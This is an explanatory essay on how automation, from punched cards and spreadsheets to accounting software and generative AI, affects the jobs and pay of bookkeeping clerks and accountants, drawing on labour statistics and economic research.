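# Automation and the displacement of workers who cannot automate their own jobs

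## What does it mean to say that a worker cannot automate their own job?

Automation displaces workers when a machine or program takes over their work and they lose their jobs or earnings as a result. Bookkeepers, accounting clerks and accountants are a good test case because software can do a growing share of their work and most of them cannot write software. Other people therefore usually decide how the work changes and who gains. The common worry is that such workers lose out because they lack the skill to automate their jobs themselves. This worry combines several claims, and one ordinary case is enough to show that they are separate.

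An accounts-payable clerk pays the suppliers of a plumbing-parts wholesaler. When an invoice arrives, the clerk compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what was delivered. If all three agree, the clerk records the bill and schedules the payment. If they disagree, the clerk finds out why, perhaps because a delivery was short or nobody entered a price rise. Then the wholesaler buys a program that reads the invoices, compares them with the other records and passes on only the ones that don't match. The clerk had no say in the purchase and could not have written the program.

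### What the program does to the clerk's job

A *task* is a single piece of work within a job, such as matching an invoice to its order. An *occupation* is a group of jobs made up of much the same tasks. US statistics count this clerk among bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists their usual duties as entering transactions, assigning costs and income to the right accounts, producing reports, and checking and reconciling figures. Some clerks also run payroll or chase overdue bills. The wholesaler's program has taken over just one of these many tasks.

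*Automation* means that a machine or program takes over a task that a person used to do, so the wholesaler has automated matching. *Augmentation* means that a tool helps a person with a task without taking it over, as when software highlights suspicious lines but the clerk still compares the documents and decides. A program that automates matching may also augment the clerk's work on disputes, if the wholesaler lets the clerk spend the freed afternoons on them.

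In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from US payroll records that, after generative AI spread, employment changed mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it.

An example with invented numbers helps explain the next two terms. Suppose the wholesaler employs five such clerks for 40 hours a week each, and each spends 24 of those hours on matching, for a total of 120 hours. The program clears nine invoices in ten, and the rest take as long as before, which is optimistic because the invoices that fail are the awkward ones. That leaves 12 hours of matching and 80 hours of other work, a total of 92 hours a week, or 2.3 full-time clerks. If the business does not grow and nobody finds the clerks other work, the wholesaler needs three people instead of five. Either condition may well fail, and economic theory helps explain when they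 hold.

Suppose the wholesaler dismisses two clerks and cuts a colleague's hours or pay. All three have suffered *displacement*. If instead two clerks retire and the wholesaler leaves their posts empty, nobody has suffered displacement, but the country has two fewer clerks. Across thousands of firms, that adds up to *occupational decline*, a fall in the number of people an occupation employs. Displacement can also happen without decline, if the wholesaler dismisses clerks while other firms are hiring more.

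An occupation can lose jobs without layoffs, as official projections for clerks illustrate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 85,600 fewer clerks' jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a fall of 6 percent. It also projects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation, so clerks' jobs could shrink by attrition alone. Layoffs may still happen, because a dismissed clerk who becomes a receptionist also counts as leaving the occupation, and a retirement in Ohio doesn't create an opening for a clerk in Texas whose employer has just bought software to do the work.

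*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or that people already use it for. It does not predict whether firms will adopt the technology. The wholesaler's clerk was exposed to matching software before the wholesaler bought any, and a clerk at a rival firm that never buys it is just as exposed. The best-known official measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), ranks occupations against one another. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agency drew on five outside sources. Three compare what AI can do with what each occupation involves, and two use records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau warns that the categories do not estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace, and that they do not separate automation from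 augmentation.

The sources on what AI could do also assume systems no later than mid-2023, so they leave out more than three years of rapid progress. All five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, but the clerk's tasks depend on one another. The clerk learned which supplier tends to bill twice by matching invoices by hand, and someone who has never done that will settle disputes more slowly.

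Exposure also only loosely predicts how people use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about their use of generative AI at work. Exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who did them used generative AI.

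### Expertise is not programming

The wholesaler's clerk knows which suppliers bill freight separately, which account a pallet of valves belongs in, and what has to be finished before the books close for the month. This is *expertise*, knowledge that a task requires and that most workers lack without training. *Technical skill* here means the ability to build or direct software that does one's own work. A person can have a lot of one and none of the other. A good programmer could write the matching program without knowing whether a disputed credit belongs in March's accounts or April's.

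Accounting requires a lot of expertise and very little programming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* says that candidates for Certified Public Accountant, the US licence for the profession, must pass a national exam and generally need 150 semester hours of college coursework, 30 more than an ordinary four-year degree. The qualities it lists as important for accountants include critical thinking, communication and attention to detail, but not writing software. Clerks do need computer skills, but by this the agency means being comfortable with spreadsheets and bookkeeping programs. In 2024, 97.2 percent of accounting and auditing jobs required more than basic people skills, according to the agency's survey of job requirements, *Accountants and auditors*. Calling these workers low-skilled because they cannot code is a mistake, and it leads to bad guesses about what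 they could do next.

Clerks and accountants are easy to confuse. An *accounting clerk* records and checks transactions, and an *accountant* prepares, interprets or audits the resulting records. Auditing clerks may correct a small copying error themselves but report a major discrepancy to senior staff, including accountants. Accountants usually need a bachelor's degree, while clerks typically need some college courses and learn much of the rest on the job.

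In the table below, the figures for clerks and the count of accountants' jobs come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Accountants' pay comes from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, part of a public database of US occupations.

| | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Accountants and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,532,400 (2025) | 1,579,800 (2024) |
| Usual schooling at entry | Some college, no degree | Bachelor's degree |
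| Median annual pay, 2025 | $50,670 | $83,680 |
| Lowest-paid tenth, 2025 | Less than $36,000 | $56,020 or less |
| Highest-paid tenth, 2025 | More than $74,550 | $144,090 or more |

The two groups are close to the same size, and the typical accountant earns about 65 percent more than the typical clerk. Clerks' median pay is still within a few hundred dollars of the median for all US workers, $50,980. Clerks who lose their jobs may have to take a pay cut, since many of the jobs that are easiest to move into pay less.

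The groups also overlap. Clerks in the best-paid tenth earn more than at least a quarter of accountants, and some clerks become accountants after more schooling and experience. Still, the two groups' outlooks differ enough that a statement about "accounting jobs" can be true of one and false of the other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecast that the wider group that includes clerks will shrink by 4.0 percent between 2025 and 2035, while the wider group that includes accountants will grow by 5.5 percent. Those figures assume that technology advances at about its historical pace. The agency concedes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that recent AI has put this assumption in some doubt.

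### Who does the automating

At the wholesaler, the employer chose and paid for the program, and it keeps whatever it saves in wages after the licence fee. The fee is the share of the gain that goes to the software vendor that wrote the program. The vendor sells the same product to many firms and has never met the clerk, but its choices about what the program can read and what it rejects determine which tasks the clerk still does.

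A clerk with technical skill could have automated the matching first by writing a script. This is *self-automation*, in which a worker automates tasks in their own job. Suppose the script cuts those 24 hours of matching to two. What the clerk gains depends on what happens to the other 22. A clerk who keeps quiet has some free time at work. A clerk who tells the manager might get a promotion, or more work for the same pay, or might see the manager give the script to the four colleagues and then conclude that the office needs only three people. Writing the script lets the clerk act first and perhaps earn a reputation, but the employer still decides staffing and pay.

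When workers are self-employed, it is often the client who automates their work. For example, a bookkeeper might keep the accounts of twenty small businesses. One of them, a café, subscribes to an app that sorts its bank transactions, and the owner stops calling. The bookkeeper now has nineteen clients, and because nobody was dismissed, there is no severance pay.

This matters more for accountants than for clerks. In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 23 percent of accountants worked in firms that sell accounting, tax, bookkeeping or payroll services, and another 5 percent worked for themselves. Only 14 percent of clerks work in the broader professional, scientific and technical sector, which includes those firms. The rest work in construction, shops, wholesalers, clinics and other businesses. So for most clerks, the relevant party is their employer.

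A worker who lacks the skill to automate their own job can still help automate someone else's. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, the official definition of accountants' work includes installing or advising on systems for recording costs. The wholesaler's accountant may well have recommended the matching program, despite being no more able to write it than the clerk was.

"Cannot" may mean that the clerk doesn't know how to write the script, or that the clerk knows how but lacks permission. A firm has good reason to restrict who can alter its payment system, because anyone who can change the matching rules can also get a fake invoice paid. A course could fix only the lack of technical skill. AI tools that take instructions in plain English greatly reduce this obstacle, but they don't give the clerk permission.

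### Three questions in one

The claim that workers who cannot automate their own jobs end up displaced depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether the jobs disappear. This question is about an occupation, and comparing the number of clerks at two dates mostly answers it.

Counting clerks does not show whether the workers are worse off, because the same fall in numbers could come from retirements or from dismissals that wreck people's finances. Finding out requires following individuals and comparing, for example, the earnings of the wholesaler's former clerks after five years with those of similar clerks whose employers never bought the program. It also requires following people who kept their jobs. Bick and colleagues note, from earlier research on technological change, that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while complementary tasks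 that it does not perform tend to gain value. A clerk valued mainly for fast, accurate matching may therefore stay employed but stop getting pay rises, while a colleague who is good at settling disputes may do better than before.

The hardest of the three questions is whether a lack of technical skill causes the displacement, and the answer determines whether teaching clerks to program would help. If the same clerk at the same wholesaler could code, the wholesaler would still buy the program. The skill matters only if it changes what happens next, for instance by letting the clerk run the new system or find a better job elsewhere.

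Comparisons between occupations are weak evidence that being able to code protects workers. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the official "very high" category of AI exposure, but TechInformed points out that employment is projected to rise nearly 4 percent for developers and fall 5 percent for the representatives by 2035. The two occupations also differ in schooling, in the rest of their tasks and in how much more of the service customers would buy if it got cheaper, and any of these could produce the gap.

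A fairer test would compare workers who do nearly the same job, some with technical skill and some without. Bick and colleagues found that people doing very similar work use AI unevenly, which suggests that such comparisons are possible. They would still be imperfect, because a clerk who learns to write scripts in the evenings probably differs from other clerks in other ways that employers reward.

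## When does automating tasks reduce the number of jobs?

The wholesaler's matching program left enough work for only three of its five clerks if the business did not grow and nobody found the clerks other work. Much of the economics of automation is about when those conditions fail.

### Fewer tasks for people, more money to spend

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a collection of tasks, each of which a firm gives to people or to machines. Making a shirt, for example, takes spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting and sales. The tasks are ordered by how much better people are at them than machines, from least to most. Machines do the tasks up to some point in this order, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point further along, leaving people with fewer tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *displacement effect*.

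Workers as a group lose from automation if it shrinks the wage bill, which equals a firm's value added (the worth of its output minus what it spent on materials and other bought-in inputs) times the share of that value it pays to labour. Suppose a firm that processes invoices for other businesses adds $1 million of value a year and pays 80 percent of it in wages. Software takes over some tasks, and labour's share drops to 60 percent. The wage bill stays at $800,000 only if value added grows by a third. With any less growth, the workers get less in total, through lower pay, fewer jobs or both.

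Value added may well grow, because the software saves money. The firm can then cut its prices, sell more and need more people for the tasks that the software does not do. This is the *productivity effect*, and its size depends on how much the automation saves. Say that an hour of matching costs the wholesaler $24 in wages. A program that does the same work for $22 saves $2 an hour, while one that does it for $2 saves $22, but both displace the same number of hours. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for firms to adopt. Their example is automated customer service. By the same logic, automation does less for total labour demand when it replaces low-paid workers, such as many clerks.

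Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting demand for labour the *reinstatement effect*. Computers took over some office work but also created work in database design and computer security, and gave administrative assistants more specialised duties. At the wholesaler, somebody now has to keep the supplier records clean enough for the program to read. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

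Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement cut labour demand by 0.48 percent a year while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement cut it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent, which reduced labour demand by about 10 percent over the thirty years. Productivity growth also slowed, so growth in the total wage bill per person fell from 2.5 percent a year to 1.33 percent.

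These are inferences, since no one observes tasks moving from people to machines across a whole economy. The method takes the change in labour's share of each industry's income, subtracts what changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain, and treats a negative remainder as automation and a positive one as new tasks. This works if markets are competitive, but if firms in an industry gained the power to charge higher margins, labour's share would fall and the method would count the fall as automation.

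National totals also don't show who gets the new work. When US farms mechanised in the nineteenth century, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent in about twenty years, but total demand for labour rose because industry was growing and employed many people. The new jobs were in factories and offices. Autor and Thompson argue in their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* that new kinds of work usually benefit different people from those whose knowledge has become outdated. They note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

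### What customers do when the price falls

The size of the productivity effect depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that wages are the only cost of the firm that processes invoices for other businesses, and that competition keeps its price equal to its costs. If new software halves the labour that each invoice needs, the price halves too. The effect on the firm's jobs then depends on how many more invoices customers send.

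*Demand elasticity* is the percentage by which purchases of a service rise when its price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is *e* at every price, then halving the price multiplies the number of invoices by 2 to the power *e*. Each invoice takes half the labour it used to, so employment changes by a factor of

0.5 × 2^*e* = 0.5^(1 − *e*)

| Demand elasticity | Invoices processed | Employment |
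|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 50% |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | up 100% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The same software at the same firm can cut jobs by half or increase them by two-fifths, depending on the elasticity of demand. The economist James Bessen derived the general rule that when labour becomes more productive, an industry's employment grows if this elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Bessen (2019) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that faster technical change creates jobs faster where demand is elastic.

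Treating wages as the only cost often makes automation look better for jobs than it is. Suppose wages are half the cost of processing an invoice, and rent, computers and other costs are the other half. Halving the labour per invoice then cuts the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers send 54 percent more invoices, and employment falls by 23 percent instead of rising by 41 percent, as it would if wages were the only cost. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for the number of jobs to hold steady. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, or pays most of it to the software vendor, the price falls less and demand grows less.

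Bessen's evidence comes from three American industries over as much as two centuries. In cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired. Later the same industry shed workers as productivity went on rising. Bessen's estimates of demand elasticity show why:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
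|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

This happens because people have many uses for cloth and value them differently. They will pay a great deal for a first set of clothes and very little for a spare pair of curtains. When cloth is expensive, people go without it for most uses, so each price cut raises demand a lot. Once cloth is cheap, nearly everyone who wants curtains has them, and further price cuts raise demand little. Bessen calls the figures very rough, and three manufacturing industries are a small sample, but the pattern explains how the same kind of progress could first create jobs and then destroy them.

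Bookkeeping could sit at either end of that curve. The wholesaler will not order more valves because matching the invoices got cheaper, so its demand for matching hardly responds to price. But if the price fell far enough, a café owner who needs accounts once a year for the tax return might start buying a monthly report on which dishes make money. Bessen's estimates don't cover office work, and the record of clerks' employment after earlier accounting machines arrived is a better guide than any analogy with cotton.

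The demand argument also assumes that people remain part of the process. If a program does the whole job, the firm hires nobody to do it, however much customers buy. Bessen thought this was rare. Of 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had since disappeared largely because of automation. But Bessen was writing in 2019, when AI still failed badly at many tasks that people do. He limited the argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because later systems might replace whole occupations. AI has improved enough since then that full automation of a job needs as much attention as partial automation.

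### Which tasks the machine takes

So far we have treated all tasks alike. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it matters a great deal whether automation takes over the hard or the easy part of a job.

They make two assumptions. The first is that expertise is a barrier to entry, because workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it. A job that includes one difficult task is therefore closed to everyone who can't do that task. The second is that tasks come in bundles, so each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. Their example is filing travel receipts, which nobody does for a living and which is hard to hand to someone else because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

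When a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, workers spend more of their time on the difficult ones. They produce more and their knowledge is still scarce, so their pay rises, but few outsiders can join them. If the machine takes over the difficult tasks instead, people who could not have done the job before can now do it, so employment rises and pay falls. Pay and employment should therefore move in opposite directions. In simpler accounts, automation just reduces demand for a kind of worker, so both fall.

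To test this, Autor and Thompson used vocabulary to score how much expertise a task needs. Specialists coin words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a word counts as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" counts because it nearly always comes from economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't count because it can appear in any subject. The scores come from a frequency guide to school and college texts, in which "luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". Everyday words such as "mop" are also rare in textbooks, so they corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. They then averaged the scores over the words in each task description and over the tasks in each occupation.

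The measure is crude. For example, it scores senior managers too low because their official duties include things like "improve efficiency". But it alone accounts for about a third of the differences in pay across 303 occupations in 1980, and about half in 2018.

Autor and Thompson compared the US government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 version of O*NET to see which tasks had been removed from occupations and which had been added. The two rarely use the same words for the same work, so they used a language model to convert each description into coordinates that place similar meanings close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close to it, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was close to it. File clerks, for example, stopped using keypunch machines and started entering data into computer systems. About two-thirds of the removed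 tasks were routine, meaning that they followed set procedures, compared with a sixth of the added tasks.

Their leading example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, both of whom did a lot of routine work in 1980. For accounting clerks, computers mostly took over basic bookkeeping and left the problem-solving. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over pricing and record checking and left counting, weighing and shelving.

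| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks employed | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

(The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of about 1.5 million clerks' jobs in 2025 does not mean that the occupation has recovered. Autor and Thompson used census surveys of households, so the two series do not join up.)

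The pattern holds well beyond clerks. Across the 303 occupations, a modest rise in expertise, a tenth of a standard deviation, went with about 1.8 percent higher pay and about 5 percent lower employment over a decade. The number of tasks mattered separately. As Acemoglu and Restrepo would expect, occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment.

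### Why did the clerks' numbers fall?

Autor and Thompson argue that the number of bookkeeping clerks fell because the work came to require more expertise, so fewer people could do it. But their model assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above one, which by Bessen's rule means that higher productivity can't reduce employment. They concede in a footnote that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. On that reading, businesses needed only so much bookkeeping and computers let fewer clerks do it, so the number of clerks could fall even if all of them were still qualified.

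Whether retraining helps a dismissed clerk depends on which explanation is right. If employers cannot find enough people with the necessary expertise, a course in settling accounts and resolving disputes leads to a job. If employers need fewer clerks, the same course adds another applicant for the remaining jobs.

The best evidence that these job changes came from the supply of workers is that pay and employment moved in opposite directions. If demand for accounting clerks had simply fallen, their pay should have fallen along with their numbers, but it rose. Inventory clerks' pay fell, though a simple rise in demand should have raised it.

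However, average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose the wholesaler's five clerks earn $18, $19, $20, $24 and $29 an hour, an average of $22. If the two lowest-paid clerks leave, the average rises 11 percent to $24.33, even though the other three earn the same as before. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from actual raises in the occupations they studied and found hints of both, but their data were not precise enough to tell them apart.

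Some of the clerks' 39 percent gain also reflected a general rise in pay. Average real pay in the same data rose over the period by roughly a quarter for all workers and by about 40 percent for women, who make up most bookkeeping clerks. These figures don't include what happened to the clerks who left, who may have retired comfortably or taken worse jobs.

The formal model also fits the clerks less well than the story does. In the model, an occupation's hardest remaining task determines who can do it. Automating the easy tasks leaves the hardest one in place, so everyone who had the job can still do it, and employment stays constant, falling only relative to less demanding occupations, which grow. But accounting clerks lost half a million jobs. In a real office, a clerk who mostly matched invoices may never have settled a dispute, so automating the matching eliminates that clerk's job and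 makes a colleague's more valuable. This is plausible, but it means the tasks were not as tightly bundled as the theory requires.

Autor and Thompson also estimated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared, then used the estimates to predict later changes. The estimates predicted changes in pay, but they had essentially no power to predict changes in employment until Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of factory machine operators. They excluded these because their model assumes that every occupation keeps some work that machines cannot do, and these four kept very little. But these are also the cases most relevant to workers who fear losing their jobs to automation.

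Autor and Thompson's model suggests that occupations that have done well so far could still lose from automation. Pay in an occupation rises as machines take over progressively harder tasks, then drops abruptly when they take over the hardest one, because anybody can do the work that is left. Autor and Thompson note that older software could follow only rules that a programmer had spelled out, while modern AI can learn from examples what people know but cannot explain. Clerks use that kind of knowledge when they judge which supplier to believe in a dispute. They gained, on average, when computers took over their easy tasks, but there is no reason to expect them to gain when machines take over the disputes.

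### Automating half a job

The argument so far treats each automated task as a separate saving, but in a real job, doing one task can make a worker better at others. Matching invoices, for example, taught the wholesaler's clerk which suppliers bill twice. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, builds a theory on this kind of learning. In this theory, automating the first few related tasks may barely change output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks then has a much larger effect.

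The economist Philip Trammell makes the same argument with a programming example, quoted in *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) on the blog Marginal Revolution. In his example, a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If an AI system writes the code but the programmer takes twice as long to debug code they didn't write, debugging fills the whole day and the AI saves no time.

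This changes the wholesaler's calculation, which assumed that the 80 hours of other work would take as long as before once the program did the matching. Suppose that clerks who no longer see the invoices take 50% longer to do that work. The 80 hours become 120, and with 12 hours of leftover matching the office needs 3.3 clerks instead of 2.3. If the other work took 2.35 times as long, the program would save no labour, and the wholesaler would do better to keep matching by hand.

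If a later program also settles the disputes, clerks no longer need to remember which supplier bills twice, so they have no reason to match invoices for practice. The office then gets the savings from both programs at once. The effect on employment still depends on demand, but if the number of invoices is fixed, the clerks' jobs would disappear quickly after years of little change. Clerks may therefore still be at risk in an office that has used matching software for a decade without losing anyone.

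The order of the steps can matter as much as the learning. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. A chain spares people from handling the work between steps, so it can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better if the steps on either side are already automated. One step that AI does badly can break the chain. Consistent with this, the paper finds that AI use clusters in adjacent steps, and that jobs use AI less when their suitable steps are scattered among unsuitable ones. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that this is why lecturing offers more scope for automation than tutoring, although the tasks are similar. A lecturer prepares material in advance, while a tutor goes back and forth with the student.

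At the wholesaler, a program might read the invoice, match it, assign it to an account and schedule the payment without a clerk. If a manager must approve each bill halfway through, the process splits into two automated parts, and someone has to handle the work between them. Removing that approval could then reduce the clerks' workload more than improving the program would.

Firms can also change which tasks make up a job, which Autor and Thompson's model does not allow. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a 2026 paper, treats this as a choice. Giving easy tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but when two people split the work, the second has to reconstruct what the first one knew. Automation favours splitting when the machine has a standard interface, but it can widen a job when operating the machine takes knowledge that the worker already has. If anyone can run the matching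 program, the wholesaler can give it to a lower-paid assistant and keep one clerk for disputes. If running it well depends on knowing the suppliers, the clerk may take it on as an extra duty, which requires knowing which mismatches matter but not how to write code.

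## What did earlier office machines and software do to bookkeepers and accountants?

Businesses have automated accounting for more than a century. In *Predicting AI job exposure* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans notes that the number of accountants kept rising as businesses adopted calculating machines, punched cards, mainframes, databases, spreadsheets and cloud software. The number of clerks did fall, but not until the late twentieth century.

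### Adding machines, punched cards and mainframes

In 1880, bookkeepers added up columns of figures by hand. Offices began buying desk adding machines to do this in the late nineteenth century. Punched cards, which Herman Hollerith developed for the 1890 US census, automated more of the work. An operator punched each sale or payment into a card, one machine sorted the cards by account, and another added them up and printed the totals. Employers chose and paid for these machines. People still had to decide which account each payment belonged in, and a growing economy produced far more payments, so the census counted many more bookkeepers in 1950 than in 1900.

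Accountants promoted the next machines, electronic computers. According to the personal site jannesklaas (2025), the accounting firm Arthur Andersen hired Joseph Glickauf in 1946 to investigate them. After a demonstration in Philadelphia, Glickauf was convinced that the computer would "outrun, outpower and outmode" every earlier device, and he built a small model, the "Glickiac", to win over sceptical accountants. In 1954 General Electric, with Arthur Andersen's help, put the payroll of its appliance plant in Kentucky on a computer. Payroll suited the computer well because clerks had followed the same rules every week, multiplying each worker's hours by a wage rate and subtracting tax and other deductions.

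In 1960 case studies of offices that had introduced computers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that a little over 80 percent of the affected employees did routine work, such as posting and checking records, filing, or running tabulating and keypunch machines (quoted in Osborne and Frey, 2018, *Automation and the future of work*). Some of the people whose work the computer took over had therefore been operating the previous generation of machines, a skill that lost its value once employers replaced those machines. The same thing happened again later. US jobs for data entry keyers fell by 66 percent between 1999 and 2018, and jobs for computer operators by more than 80 percent, according to Handel (2022), in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, an article for the Bureau.

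Some observers in the 1950s and 1960s expected computers to cause massive job losses, and Congress held hearings. The worry faded in the late 1960s, when growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. In 1980, after some 25 years of business computing, the United States still had about 1.6 million accounting clerks, according to the census data that Autor and Thompson used.

### The spreadsheet

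The spreadsheet was the first of these technologies that an accountant could buy and run without asking anyone.

The spreadsheet began as a large sheet of paper, or several taped together, on which an accountant set out a business's costs and revenues in rows and columns. Many of the figures were totals of other figures, so changing one number meant erasing and redoing every total that depended on it. Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, recalls in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015) that one small change could take a day. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, daydreamed in class about a blackboard that would recalculate itself, and wrote a program that did this on the new Apple II computer. Sneider saw a prototype in a local computer shop and became the program's first registered owner when it went on sale in 1979 as VisiCalc,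 for $99.

Each cell of an electronic spreadsheet contains either a number or a formula that refers to other cells. Suppose the plumbing-parts wholesaler's accountant enters monthly sales of $400,000, a margin of 30 percent and rent of $20,000. One cell multiplies sales by the margin to give $120,000, and the next subtracts the rent to give $100,000. If the accountant changes the margin to 28 percent, the program updates these cells to $112,000 and $92,000 and recalculates any others that depend on them.

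Writing these formulas is a simple kind of programming. The accountant has to state exactly what to calculate, but the program works out the order of the calculations, and the layout matches what the accountant already used on paper. Lotus 1-2-3 (1983) added charts and a simple database, and both it and Microsoft's Excel (1985) let users save a series of steps as a "macro" and replay it. People with no training in programming were automating their own calculations, which makes this the clearest historical case of self-automation.

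Accountants as a group did well. Once computers made recalculation fast, clients asked for more of it, to see what would happen if they hired more staff, charged a little less or borrowed more money. Bessen's rule about elastic demand seems to apply, but recalculation alone cannot explain the extra work. If a revision takes eight hours on paper and five minutes on a computer, a client who used to ask for one revision would have to ask for 96 to keep the accountant just as busy. The extra hours must have come mostly from related tasks, such as choosing which possibilities to test, building the model and explaining the answer.

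Clerks could buy VisiCalc too, but it helped them less than it helped accountants. Goldstein reports that spreadsheet software replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks. A clerk whose job was mainly to do sums could finish them faster with a spreadsheet but had little other work left, while clients took their what-if questions to the accountant. On this reading, both groups had access to the same easy tool, but accountants had more work left that it couldn't do. However, Sneider is only one enthusiast, and one career cannot show whether accountants who adopted VisiCalc early did better than those who waited.

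Workers who automated their own work were also responsible for the mistakes. Goldstein mentions a J.P. Morgan trader who lost $6 billion partly because of a simple error in a spreadsheet formula.

### Packaged and cloud software

Accounting programs automated the recordkeeping that spreadsheets did not. When books were kept on paper, a clerk recorded a $500 credit sale to a builder in a journal, then copied it into the sales account and the builder's account. At the end of the month, a clerk checked that the two sides of the ledger balanced and, if they didn't, looked for the copying error. With packaged accounting programs such as QuickBooks, which Intuit launched in the early 1990s, the user enters the sale once and the program updates every affected account. Larger companies bought systems that also linked the accounts to purchasing, stock and payroll. Cloud versions, which spread from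 the late 2000s, import transactions directly from the bank and let the business owner and an outside accountant see the same books.

Owners and finance managers bought these accounting packages, as employers had bought mainframes. The packages took over more of a clerk's daily work than the spreadsheet did, because bookkeeping is mostly posting and balancing. This is a reason to doubt the popular story that VisiCalc and Excel alone eliminated clerks' jobs.

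Tax software had a less obvious effect on the number of tax preparers. The occupation grew from 69,000 jobs in 2000 to 96,000 in 2008, when tax software was already widely available, then fell to 87,000 by 2018. Handel found that it had never reached 100,000 jobs, although a writer Handel cites thought the leading tax program was doing the work of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers.

### Checking the famous numbers

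The usual summary of this history is that the United States has lost 400,000 accounting clerks since 1980 and gained 600,000 accountants. The estimate comes from an episode of Planet Money, a podcast from the US broadcaster NPR, that first ran in 2015, according to WUSF's *Episode 606* (2017). Many others have repeated it, including the BBC in *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

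Autor and Thompson's census figures support Planet Money's estimate of the decline in clerks, showing a loss of about 510,000 over the slightly longer period from 1980 to 2018. The estimate understates how far the occupation shrank relative to others, because total US employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, from roughly 99 million people to 149 million. If the number of clerks had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 2.4 million in 2015, or 1.2 million more than Planet Money's estimate implies.

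The growth in accountants' jobs is harder to check because recent counts differ by several hundred thousand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,449,800 jobs for accountants and auditors in 2021. A Bloomberg analysis of the Bureau's data, cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, found 1.6 million accountants after a loss of 340,000 in five years, which implies about 1.9 million at the start. If accountants have gained 600,000 jobs since 1980, there were between 0.85 and 1.3 million of them that year, and their number has grown by roughly 45 to 70 percent. Accountants clearly fared better than the clerks, but that growth is only about as fast as that of total employment, or somewhat faster.

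The counts disagree partly because they measure different things. Household surveys usually count each person once, by main job. The Bureau's projections count jobs, mostly from a survey of employers, so a bookkeeper with two employers counts twice. The projections also add self-employed people, whom the employer survey leaves out. This matters a lot in accounting, where Handel's tables show 61,100 tax preparers in the employer survey for 2009 and 95,800 in the projections data for 2008.

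The employer survey collects its data in May and November, so it can miss seasonal jobs in tax preparation, an industry that had 166,500 jobs in February 2019 but averaged 96,700 over the year.

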